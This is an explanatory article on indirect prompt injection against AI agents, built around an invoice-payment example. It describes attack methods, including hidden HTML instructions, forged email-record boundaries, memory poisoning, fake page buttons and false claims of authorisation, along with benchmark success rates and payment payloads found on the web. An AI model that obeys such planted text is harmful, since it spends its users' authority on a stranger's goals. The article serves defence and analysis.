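# Who authored an AI agent's action: indirect prompt injection and the line between agent and attacker

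## How outside text becomes an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may search the web, open a mailbox, edit files or pay a bill, and the agent uses them with permissions granted by a person or company. Much of what it reads comes from people with no authority over it, such as the sender of an email, the writer of a web page or the last editor of a shared document. Their text can still change what the agent does next, and when someone arranges this on purpose, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection. The resulting action, such as a payment, is taken in the user's name even though a stranger may have chosen it.

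In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent (Fortune, 2025). By December, OpenAI had said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The problem persists because of how an agent arrives at any action.

### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm has given an assistant two tools, one that reads the firm's mailbox and one that makes payments from its bank account. A supplier's email about an invoice for 4,800 euros has arrived, and an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the firm's assistant would go through the same ones:

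1. The software around the model assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request. All the text that the model has before it when it chooses its next step is its context.
2. The software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens that continue the sequence.
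3. The new tokens form either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the model requests the day's emails.
4. The software carries out the call, appends the result to the context, supplier's email and all, and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user and no further tool call.

The model never touches the bank. It produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into deeds.

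In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so text the agent has read carries over into later prompts. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a sentence in the supplier's email may still affect a choice the agent makes long after opening it. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. An agent may also keep a memory of preferences and summaries between sessions, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) lists planting text in that memory as one way to attack an agent.

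He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on a defence of that name, give the loop a compact notation. The context at step $t$ is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A$ stands for the agent's past actions and $O$ for the observations, that is, everything the tools have returned. The next action is a random draw from the distribution that the model assigns to possible actions given this context:

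$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t).$$

An attacker who can write part of an observation turns $O_t$ into $O'_t$, and the next step's context into $H'_{t+1}$. This changes the input to the policy $\pi$ but leaves the policy itself and the employee's request unchanged. Because the action is a random draw, an email that steers the agent once may fail the next time.

### Instructions and data in one stream

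The notation separates the user's task from the tools' results, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts of this sequence. In Bolin's account, every item in the initial prompt has one of four roles, which are system, developer, user and assistant, from highest to lowest priority. The output of a tool call is added as its own type of item. These labels, or role tags, are part of the same sequence, and a tag works only to the extent that the model has been trained to respect it. Models sometimes misidentify the source of text.

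Databases, by contrast, can keep commands separate from input. They take commands in a language called SQL, and for nearly thirty years attackers have exploited websites that paste a visitor's input straight into a command. When a visitor types a fragment of SQL into the name field, such a site passes it on and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command in advance with blanks for the input, and the database engine can only treat whatever fills a blank as a value.

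*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against treating the two as the same fault with the same kind of fix. Its author, David C, acknowledges that they are similar, since in both cases data acts as an instruction. In his example, a recruiter's system is told to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the system to approve him for interview. But a database engine treats instructions and data as different things, and parameterised queries enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so there is no built-in difference to enforce. David C infers that nobody may ever fix the vulnerability completely, and that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

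Although a model works by predicting tokens, developers can train it, with some success, to report on an email's instructions rather than obey them. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the attempts OpenAI knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the trained model refuses. It gives no figures, and OpenAI can count only the attempts it notices. Training also lacks the guarantee of a parameterised SQL query, which holds against every input, including those nobody has thought of yet. It makes a model less likely to obey a stranger, but an attacker can keep rephrasing the instructions.

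### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the user did the injecting. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the application plants text where the application is likely to retrieve it. They argued that for a model connected to tools, processing untrusted text comes close to executing untrusted code. They demonstrated attacks on the GPT-4 version of Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. When Bing Chat read the open page from the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, text on the page could affect the model even if a human visitor could not see it.

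Besides using web pages, an attacker can send an email to a mailbox that an assistant processes, hide text in an image, or plant a short passage that directs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. He can also trick the victim into copying a snippet from his website and pasting it into the chat, which puts the attacker's words under the user's own role tag. Greshake and colleagues also noted that an attacker might not have to script the attack, because a model given only a goal could issue search queries and find means of persuasion to serve it. This was a qualitative observation on the models of early 2023. If it holds for an agent with tools, the model may work out the details of an attacker's goal itself, so that no human has written the tool call that runs.

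NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes direct prompt injection as an attack by the system's main user, who adds his own instructions to the higher-trust instructions of the application's designer. An example is a customer who types an order to disregard the shop's rules into the shop's chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce, such as its refusal to help with a crime. NIST treats it as an attack by the user, but adds that a third party can use jailbreaking techniques in text that he plants.

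Sources disagree about what counts as prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, includes jailbreaking, while the programmer Simon Willison (2024) maintains that the two are different. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only when a third party misleads the model. Researchers also dispute where harmless influence ends and indirect injection begins. In deciding whose action it was, who wrote the text matters more than how it was worded. A user who jailbreaks a model makes the request himself, whereas in a third-party injection someone other than the user writes the words that lead to the action.

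Those words need not look like an attack. OpenAI has published an email, reported to it by outside researchers in 2025, that was written as a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary office business, the sender wrote that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. OpenAI found that the attack worked in 50% of tests when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process and to check every source. That figure comes from one email and one request, so it is little guide to how often other attacks succeed. The sender's method was to claim falsely that the assistant was already authorised to do what the sender wanted.

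### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy." *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true," from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, could write debugging notes to any file a user named. The compiler also had permission to write in a company directory where it collected statistics and where the company kept its billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging notes. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records.

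A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone else's purpose. Hardy attributes the confusion to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. He finds no obvious culprit, since the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and confers the right to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he had none.

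The firm's assistant is in a worse position than the compiler. The person who misled the compiler was its user, but the sender of an email has no authority over the assistant. The compiler also took a file name in a field meant for file names, while an agent reads free-form text, in which a stranger can propose any purpose. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that engineers can fix the classical kind but can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful.

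Valid credentials make a steered action look like the user's own. When the assistant calls the payment tool, the bank receives a correct login, a payee and an amount, just as it would if the employee had ordered the payment. The login shows that the assistant had permission to pay, but not what text led to the call. Siu and colleagues conclude more generally that security is a relation between an action and its context, so it can't be judged from the action alone. In their example, the same request to delete a file can be tidying up or sabotage, depending on who made it and what the user's task was.

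### Three versions of one invoice

The assistant's principals, the parties entitled to direct it, are the firm and the employee who uses it. The supplier is not a principal, so its email is outside text, like anything else in the context that no principal wrote. It is harder to establish the delegation, which covers what the employee has authorised the assistant to do and how far outside text may decide the details. Three versions of the 4,800 euro invoice differ mainly in the delegation.

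In case 1, the employee asks for a summary of the mail, the sender of an email asks for payment, and the assistant pays. If the sender meant to steer the assistant, this is what He and colleagues call a control-flow attack, which makes an agent use a tool that the user's task did not need. Summarizing mail requires only the mailbox, so the payment stands out. Yet practically every invoice is a request for payment. The supplier may have written an honest reminder to a human bookkeeper, and the firm may well owe the money. If nobody intended an attack, it is unclear whether there was one and, if not, who decided that the firm should pay that day.

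In Case 2, the employee tells the assistant to pay the invoices that are due, and the email gives a false new account number for the supplier. The assistant calls the expected tool with the expected amount, and only the account number is wrong. He and colleagues call this a data-flow attack and consider such attacks generally harder to defend against, since removing the payment tool would also stop the assistant from paying the invoices. The parameterised query would not help either, because an account number is data, and a system that kept data and instructions perfectly apart would still send the money to the wrong account. The email need not contain any commands, and a human bookkeeper might have been deceived too. The employee did expect the assistant to take details from the invoices, but it is unclear whether that expectation covered a change of account. Relying on a false statement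 may also be a different kind of failure from obeying a stranger's order.

In case 3 the employee tells the assistant to do whatever the email asks, and the assistant pays the 4,800 euros it requests. It is unclear from the employee's instruction whether the task needed the payment tool, because the employee left the content of the task to the sender. The distinction between control flow and data flow is therefore of little help. He et al. exclude such cases, which they call "pure explicit delegation", from the scope of their defence. If the user has authorised a text to determine an action fully, and an attacker can edit that text, the attacker does not need injection. When a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, for example, the attacker can simply add an item. The exclusion is narrow. If a user tells an agent to read a web page and write to Alice if the page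 is in English and to Bob if it is not, the page may properly determine which of them the agent writes to, but a message to Carol would still require an attack.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises users to give explicit instructions rather than ones as broad as the one in case 3. This is sensible advice for the employee beforehand, but it does not settle whose payment it was if the employee gives the broad instruction anyway, or whether anyone can authorise in advance whatever a stranger has written.

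## Listing who can write what the agent reads

In the three invoice cases, the assistant read only the firm's mail. Suppose the firm now lets it look up suppliers on the web and keep notes between sessions, gives it a written procedure for handling invoices, and has it exchange messages with a second agent that does the firm's purchasing. Each addition lets more people put text in front of the model. Unless the firm knows who those people are, it can't say who might have chosen a payment.

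### How to take the inventory

A channel is any route by which text gets into the context. The obvious way to list channels is to go through the agent's tools, but this leaves out whatever the software adds without a tool call, such as saved notes and standing instructions. It is safer to start from the context and work backwards:

1. Run the agent on a few ordinary tasks and save the complete context that the software sends to the model at each step.
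2. Trace every passage to its source. Go down to single fields, since the sender line and the body of an email have different authors.
3. For each source, list everyone who can change it, including outside companies and members of the public.
4. Note whether the channel exists to give the agent instructions, whether the user sees the text, and how long its effect lasts.
5. Find everything that the agent can both write and later read, such as notes and files. Add to its writers everyone whose text the agent may have read before writing.

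Step 5 tends to lengthen the list most. If the assistant may save notes after reading the mail, anyone who can email the firm can also influence those notes.

The list of writers should include people whom the firm trusts. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, one of which is whether the system's own policy labels the source as trusted. An email, a memory entry or a message from another agent can be trusted or untrusted, depending on that policy. A system that trusts all internal mail will also trust mail from a dishonest colleague. Because the firm chooses the label, the inventory should first record who can actually write to each channel.

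An agent can receive text that a browser doesn't display, so the entry on visibility should name the screen where a person could see the text. Even then, the person may not understand it, for instance if the author encoded it in a form that the model can decode but the person can't.

A person reading an email sees the formatted message, while an assistant may receive all the text in the underlying code. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney used ordinary web formatting to hide instructions in an email, and they took over a summarising program in a laboratory. The program had no defences, so the test is weak evidence about commercial assistants, but it shows that a person cannot reliably check what an agent read by opening the email.

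Tool results often mix content from several authors. If the firm's payment tool also returns recent transactions, the bank supplies the dates and amounts, but whoever sends the firm money writes the reference line. A stranger could put a sentence in front of the assistant by sending the firm one cent.

Tool descriptions and instruction files carry instructions by design. A tool's developer writes its description to tell the model what the tool does and when to use it. That developer may work for another company and may change the description later. A skill is a file of directions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and a project instruction file gives directions for working in a folder of code or documents. Anyone with permission to edit such a file can direct the agent, and so can whoever wrote a skill the firm has downloaded.

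When an agent reads messages from another agent, the people who can write what it reads include everyone who can write what the other agent reads. If the purchasing agent reads suppliers' catalogues, a supplier can get text to the invoice assistant through it. Forcepoint, a security company, lists these handoffs between agents among the places where an AI system may read something other than what the human sees.

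Even the user's own request needs a row, because some links open an assistant with a message already filled in by whoever made the link. A browser agent may also react to clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, which starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. The agent did not check that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one and make the agent read the user's mail without having to plant any text.

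For the extended invoice assistant, the inventory might look like this:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Instructions by design? | Does the employee see it? | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | The employee; makers of prepared links; authors of pasted text | Yes | Yes, though perhaps without reading it | The session |
| Web pages | Site owners; people who post reviews or comments | No | Only the displayed part, and only on opening the page | The session, or longer if the assistant saves a note |
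| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | No, though an invoice asks for payment | Only the displayed part, and only on opening the email | The session, or longer if the assistant saves a note |
| Results from the payment tool | The bank; payers, through the reference line | No | In the bank's own records | The session, or longer if the assistant saves a note |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' developers | Yes | Rarely | Every session until a developer changes them |
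| Invoice procedure (a skill file) | Staff with permission to edit; the original author, if downloaded | Yes | On opening the file | Every invoice task until someone edits it |
| Long-term memory | The assistant, and through it anyone whose text it has read | In part, since it holds preferences and rules | On a settings page, if there is one | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Messages from the purchasing agent | That agent, and through it anyone whose text it has read | Often | Rarely | The task, or longer if either agent saves a note |

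A line in the procedure or the assistant's memory can affect every later payment, and the employee has little reason to look at it. An email that the assistant does not save can influence it only until the session ends, although a firm would naturally worry about email first because any stranger can send one.

The table also depends on text staying in its own row, an assumption that an attacker can exploit. Memory poisoning moves a stranger's text from a web page or email into the agent's memory. Agent data injection leaves the text where it is but makes it look like data from a more trusted source.

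### Memory poisoning

An agent with long-term memory puts relevant entries back into the context of later tasks, so a false entry can steer it long after an attacker planted it. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* gives the example of a travel assistant. An attacker publishes a page of travel advice with a hidden passage that names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant finds the page during a search. A separate program strips out the formatting and passes on all the text, including the hidden passage, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

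The same thing could happen to the invoice firm. In March, the assistant reads in an email that a supplier has changed banks, and it notes the new account number. In April, the supplier sends an honest invoice without bank details, the employee says to pay it, and the assistant takes the account number from its notes. Someone who examined only the April session would find an honest invoice, a proper request and a wrong payment, apparently caused by the assistant's own note.

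Faizan's piece is a threat model illustrated by a short program. The program's "agent" saves whatever matches a few fixed phrases, so it shows the route an attack would take but not how often a real model would store such a claim. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

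Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory as a form of marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Many were attached to buttons offering an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled message containing a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The message arrived as the user's request, so a defence that treats only web pages and emails as untrusted would let it through.

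Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or how many false memories resulted. It said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The usual remedy is for users to review their stored memories, where the product allows it, and delete any they don't recognise. This works better for an unfamiliar company's name than for an account number, because few people know account numbers by heart.

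A memory entry that has lost its source is hard to judge. Chang and colleagues point out that a malicious rule from an untrusted source, once stored, may return to the context as trusted guidance. Restricting what untrusted sources can cause does not cover this unless something also controls what enters the memory and how the agent reuses it. Faizan proposes storing each entry with its source, its date, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. An entry gets 40 points if it contradicts an older one and 20 if it changes payment details. A supplier's genuine change of bank would get the same 60 points as a fraudulent one, so the score doesn't show who wrote the email. It can make the assistant ask the employee, which is what the firm would want in this case.

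### Agent data injection

Most tools return records with named fields. An email tool might return a sender, a subject and a body for every message. The email service fills in the sender, while the stranger who wrote the email controls the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the stranger writes a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another. Ordinary software still reads this as one email, but the model may read it as two, the second apparently from whomever the attacker named. If the employee has told the assistant to pay only what the head of accounts approves, the attacker can fake that approval in the second email.

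Choi and colleagues write $I$ for the instructions, $D_T$ for data that the tool or the agent generates itself, $D_U$ for data that outsiders can control, and $D_A$ for what the attacker adds to it. A successful attack makes the model behave almost as if the addition belonged to the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U)).$$

The double bar means that one text contains the other. In the more familiar kind of injection, the attacker's text acts as part of $I$, and the agent takes up a new task. Here $I$ is unchanged, and the agent keeps doing what the user asked but is mistaken about who wrote what.

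Escaping is a standard protection against forged structure. The software puts a mark before any quotation mark in the body so that a program reading the record treats the quotation mark as an ordinary character. Programs always follow this rule, but a language model may still treat an escaped quotation mark as structure. The attack worked on GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of tests with escaped quotation marks, and in 38.8% when the researchers replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs, which have no structural meaning in the format. The attack could therefore work with only a rough imitation of the format, while an attack on a database needs exactly the right characters.

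These figures come from a benchmark of 157 test cases, built from seven kinds of tool response, including emails, calendar entries, comments on software projects and web pages. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions such as who had written the first comment, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's data. The success rates were 31.3% to 43.3% for records in JSON, a common format with named fields, and 33.3% to 100% for web pages. In JSON, forged fields that did not form a complete record succeeded less often, in 11.8% to 20.0% of tests. The benchmark measures how often a model misreads its input, but not whether the misreading leads to a harmful action.

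To test actions, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking and similar tools. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2 without additional defences, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with only 0.2% of 935 injected instructions. With various defences in place, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, but data injections still succeeded in up to 50.0%. One strict defence stopped every data injection, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

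The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because the 935 instructions came with the existing benchmark and developers had time to train models against attacks of that kind, while the 108 data injections were new. Developers may now narrow the gap by training on data injections too. The result still shows that a low success rate for injected instructions is not evidence that an agent can tell whose data it is reading.

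Choi and colleagues also attacked products in use. They wrote a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same identifying number as the shop's real "Buy Now" button. When asked to summarise the reviews, three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) would try to read further and make a purchase by mistake. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation first, but only for permission to click an element, without specifying which one. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random labels that a reviewer can't predict.

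The inventory therefore needs separate entries for an email's sender line and its body, rather than a single row for "emails". The entry for the sender line should note that it is reliable only as long as the model can identify where the body ends.

### What searches of the public web have found

An attacker who uses email has to choose his victims, but anyone can put text on a web page and wait for an agent to read it. Google searched for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases. Most pages that contain these phrases are articles about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then sorted the pages by apparent intent and by whether the passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

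Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of detections Google classed as malicious rose by 32%. Google published no totals, so this could be a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. Changes in which pages the archive included might also explain some of the rise. Most of what Google found was crude, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

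A smaller search at Forcepoint found attempts to obtain money. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the company found by searching for four phrases of the same sort. A comment in one page's code gave a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for sending it. Another page used its metadata, which browsers do not display, to direct agents to a donation link at Stripe, a payment company. Sewani infers from the detailed PayPal instructions that their author meant them for immediate use, though a prankster could have copied the same steps.

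Sewani also writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the evidence is the text of the pages, and Sewani names no agent that paid. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took the reuse of similar text on several sites as a sign of organised tools.

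Scanning web pages can show how many contain injected instructions, but not how many agents followed them. For that, an investigator needs records from the agent's side showing whether it opened the page, what text the software passed to the model, which tools it had and what it did next. A single page with payment instructions can do more damage than a thousand others if it is the only one read by an agent that can make payments.

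The scans also miss much of what an agent reads. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including private email. A search for familiar phrases can't find an attack that doesn't use them, such as the false account number in case 2 or an imitation email record that doesn't mention AI. The number of pages found is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of agents steered.

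### Who plants text, and why

The person who plants text is often the site's owner, and many who do so mean no harm. Google found hidden text that told AI assistants to adopt a silly tone or add useful context to their summaries. Other site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business, much as they would once have tried to rank higher in search results. Some wanted to keep agents out, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found commands to delete the visitor's files, which it thought unlikely to work, and a few attempts to extract data, including one that looked like an experiment.

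Sewani calls the people behind all ten pages attackers, but some of the texts may have had a milder purpose. One claims that a copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to discuss the page and tells them to write a poem about corn instead. The site owner may simply be protesting against AI summaries. Another asks for a secret key and tells AI assistants not to reveal "the flag". Sewani treats this as attempted theft, but contestants in security competitions also hunt for a "flag", so the author may have wanted to stop them from cheating. The page's code alone doesn't show which the author intended.

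The companies in Microsoft's study were all legitimate businesses. They probably thought of their buttons as advertising, but a user who later asks for a neutral recommendation can get a biased one without knowing it. An author's good intentions don't settle whether an agent should ever follow an instruction it finds in a web page.

Defenders also plant text, as in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), where the agent is the intruder. Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alarm when someone opens them. Its researchers wrote a short text about a subject that the intruding model's safety mechanisms are likely to block, such as dangerous biology for Western models or politically sensitive topics for Chinese ones, and put it inside a decoy. When the agent reads the decoy, those mechanisms stop it from continuing.

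The researchers built an imitation of a company's cloud account, with about 300 resources and ten weaknesses, and had agents running on five models attack it with and without the decoy. Over 152 runs, agents gained full administrator access 57% of the time without the decoy and 5% with it. They completed at least one of the ten attacks in 91% of runs without the decoy and 15% with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of its runs without the decoy and in none with it. Kimi K2.6 resisted the decoy best, but its rate of completing an attack still fell from 80% to 22%.

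Tracebit has since made the technique an option in its product, so it has a stake in these numbers. They rest on only about 15 runs per model in each condition, if the runs were evenly divided. The researchers chose the texts after discarding most candidates in earlier trials. They did not test models without safety restrictions or agents that had been warned of such decoys. An attacker who expects a decoy could switch models or filter what the agent reads.

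The decoy is itself an indirect prompt injection, but here the agent works for an intruder and the defender wrote the text. A firm that uses such decoys should still list them in its inventory, because its own assistant may open one. Tracebit suggests choosing text that stops other companies' models but not the firm's own.

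## Deciding which outside instructions an agent may follow

The inventory shows who can give the invoice assistant text to read, but the firm still has to decide what each of those people may ask for. It can't forbid all requests, because suppliers send invoices to request payment and require visitors to log in to their websites, and an assistant that ignored both would get little done. Researchers have proposed three main ways to tell a legitimate request from an attack, which lead to different conclusions about the three invoice payments.

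### Any instruction found in data

The oldest definition suits programs that apply one fixed command to separate data, such as a filter that reads an email and decides whether the sender is selling something. *StruQ* (2024) describes prompt injection as diverting such a program into executing an instruction hidden in the data. When the data should contain no commands to obey, some developers run a classifier over incoming text to find any, and others train the model to ignore them.

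The best-known formal definition is narrower. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) distinguishes the target task, which the application is supposed to do, from an injected task. An attack changes the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. An instruction that merely sits in the data isn't yet an attack, though Siu and colleagues at one point summarise the paper as if it were. They object that counting every such instruction would make every recipe an attack, which applies to many detectors but not to the formal definition. The definition has a different problem with agents, which can do both tasks in the same run. In case 1, the assistant can summarise the mail as asked and then pay the invoice.

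Agents also need some of the instructions they find. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for defences, is based on the observation that most instructions in third-party material are harmless and useful, like a checkout page's request to log in first. It reports that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that Choi and colleagues used, require an agent to revise its plan. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still fail at ordinary work. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that work in a computer's command line, where helpful cues and distracting orders appear in the same places. A model that has learned to ignore anything phrased as an order would ignore both. Siu and colleagues cite a detector that cut successful attacks on AgentDojo by 86% but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the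 agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority to tool results, quoted text or the model's own earlier messages. The model should ignore instructions in them unless OpenAI, a developer or a user has delegated authority to that text. This exception allows the model to follow helpful instructions, such as those in an attached procedure that an employee tells it to follow.

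This leaves open how much the employee has delegated. Under the limit set in *On Task, Off Track* (2026), outside content may inform a task and guide how the agent does it, but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. This rules out the payment in case 1, because paying is a departure from summarising. It does not rule out the false account number in case 2, where the assistant never leaves its task.

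### An unauthorised source and an action off the task

In their March 2026 framework, Siu and colleagues count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if it comes from a source without authority and the resulting action fails to serve the user's objective. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F meets only the first condition when the user has asked for dinner. An emailed instruction to send out all the customer data meets both when the user has asked for a summary.

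The definition is part of a wider account in which an agent's action is secure only if it has four properties. Task alignment requires that the user's objective is permitted and that the run as a whole still pursues it. A cooking assistant sent to buy ingredients violates task alignment if it adds a frying pan on its own initiative. Action alignment requires each individual step to serve that objective. Source authorisation requires the instructions behind a step to come from authenticated sources, and data isolation requires information to go only where its source has permission to send it. An assistant that mentions one customer's budget to another violates data isolation even if nobody attacked it.

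To check these properties, someone would need answers to five questions. Siu and colleagues write each as an "oracle function", an idealised source of correct answers that real defences can only approximate. (Their $H$ is a judgement about objectives and has nothing to do with the context $H_t$ in *AttriGuard*.)

| Function | Question | What it would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| $H_p$ | What is the user's objective? | What the user meant, including limits left unspoken |
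| $H_{Tr}$ | Does the run so far serve that objective? | Where a legitimate subtask ends and a new project begins |
| $H_a$ | Does the proposed action serve it? | What the action will do in the world, such as whose account a payment reaches |
| $I$ | Which inputs acted as instructions for this action? | What caused the model to choose it |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | Where did each input come from? | The history of every passage, through summaries, saved notes and other agents |

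The paper describes $I$ as an unsolved problem, since nobody can yet reliably tell from a model which sentence led to which action. It also notes that $I$ gives a yes or no answer although influence comes in degrees. A defence can use a second language model to evaluate the $H$ functions, but that model may be inconsistent, and an attacker can try to mislead it too. The framework covers only one agent working for one user, so it has no rule for what the invoice assistant should accept from the purchasing agent.

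With the sources of an action's instructions written as $s$, the authenticated sources as $S_{auth}$ and the user's objective as $o_0$, an action $a_t$ results from indirect injection when, for some source,

$$s \notin S_{auth} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 0,$$

where $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of the run so far. A great deal depends on what it means for an action to serve an objective. Siu and colleagues first say that it must contribute to the objective. Later they rule that a cooking assistant may not look up the user's medical records for dietary restrictions, because suggesting recipes doesn't require it. Yet the records plainly could contribute to a better suggestion. The judgement seems to rest on what the user would permit, which is a different matter from usefulness.

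The same uncertainty leads to a contradiction about payments. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe website tells it to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, even though the purchase serves the user's objective, because only the user should choose the card. But their formal condition for source authorisation is

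$$s \in S_{auth} \quad \text{or} \quad H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1.$$

An action that serves the objective satisfies the source condition, whoever asked for it. Action alignment already requires every secure action to serve the objective, so no action can fail the source condition alone. Under the formula, the website may therefore choose the card. The definition of injection excludes that choice, as well as text that only nudges an agent from one acceptable product to another. One possible fix is to list the details that only a principal may decide, such as the card or the payee, and to check who set them separately from whether the action is useful.

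### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, so a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to an employer. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the theory from disclosures to actions and treats prompt injection as a breach of such norms.

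They object to the older definition by describing an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. That statement isn't an instruction, and a filter that removed it would also remove genuine approvals. The right response depends on whether the head of department approved the refund.

Five parameters describe a flow. For the payment in case 2, they would be:

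- The sender is whoever originated the request, which may be the supplier or someone writing in its name.
- The receiver is whoever gets the result of the action, here the holder of the account.
- The subject is whoever has data or interests at stake. The firm stands to lose its money, and the real supplier may go unpaid.
- The information type is what the agent discloses or does, here a payment of 4,800 euros.
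- The transmission principle is the condition that makes the flow permissible. For an agent, this is the user's delegation, here the employee's instruction to pay the invoices that are due.

An attacker can supply a false value for one of these parameters that would make the action proper if it were true. Polished text that imitates a system message misstates its sender, and even a crude order to disregard earlier instructions claims an authority that its writer lacks. An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and argue that acting would be right, for instance because an important client is waiting. Even without an attacker, an agent can go wrong when one message contains several requests and the agent treats permission for one as permission for another.

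The theory handles lies better than a rule about commands does, but it relies on a very broad concept. A human bookkeeper who pays a forged invoice takes part in the same kind of breach, yet nobody would call that prompt injection. The theory also needs a norm to start from, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about norms and that users delegate in casual, ambiguous language.

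### Verdicts on the three invoices

| Payment | Any instruction in data | Unauthorised source and action off the task | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the employee wants a summary and the assistant pays | Attack | Attack, even if the supplier was honest | Breach, since the employee allowed only reading |
| Case 2: the email gives a false account number | Depends on the wording | Depends on whether $H_a$ takes account of who owns the account | Breach, since the receiver is false |
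| Case 3: the employee says to do whatever the email asks | Attack, if obeying any instruction in data counts | No attack, whatever the email asks | Depends on what such an order normally covers |

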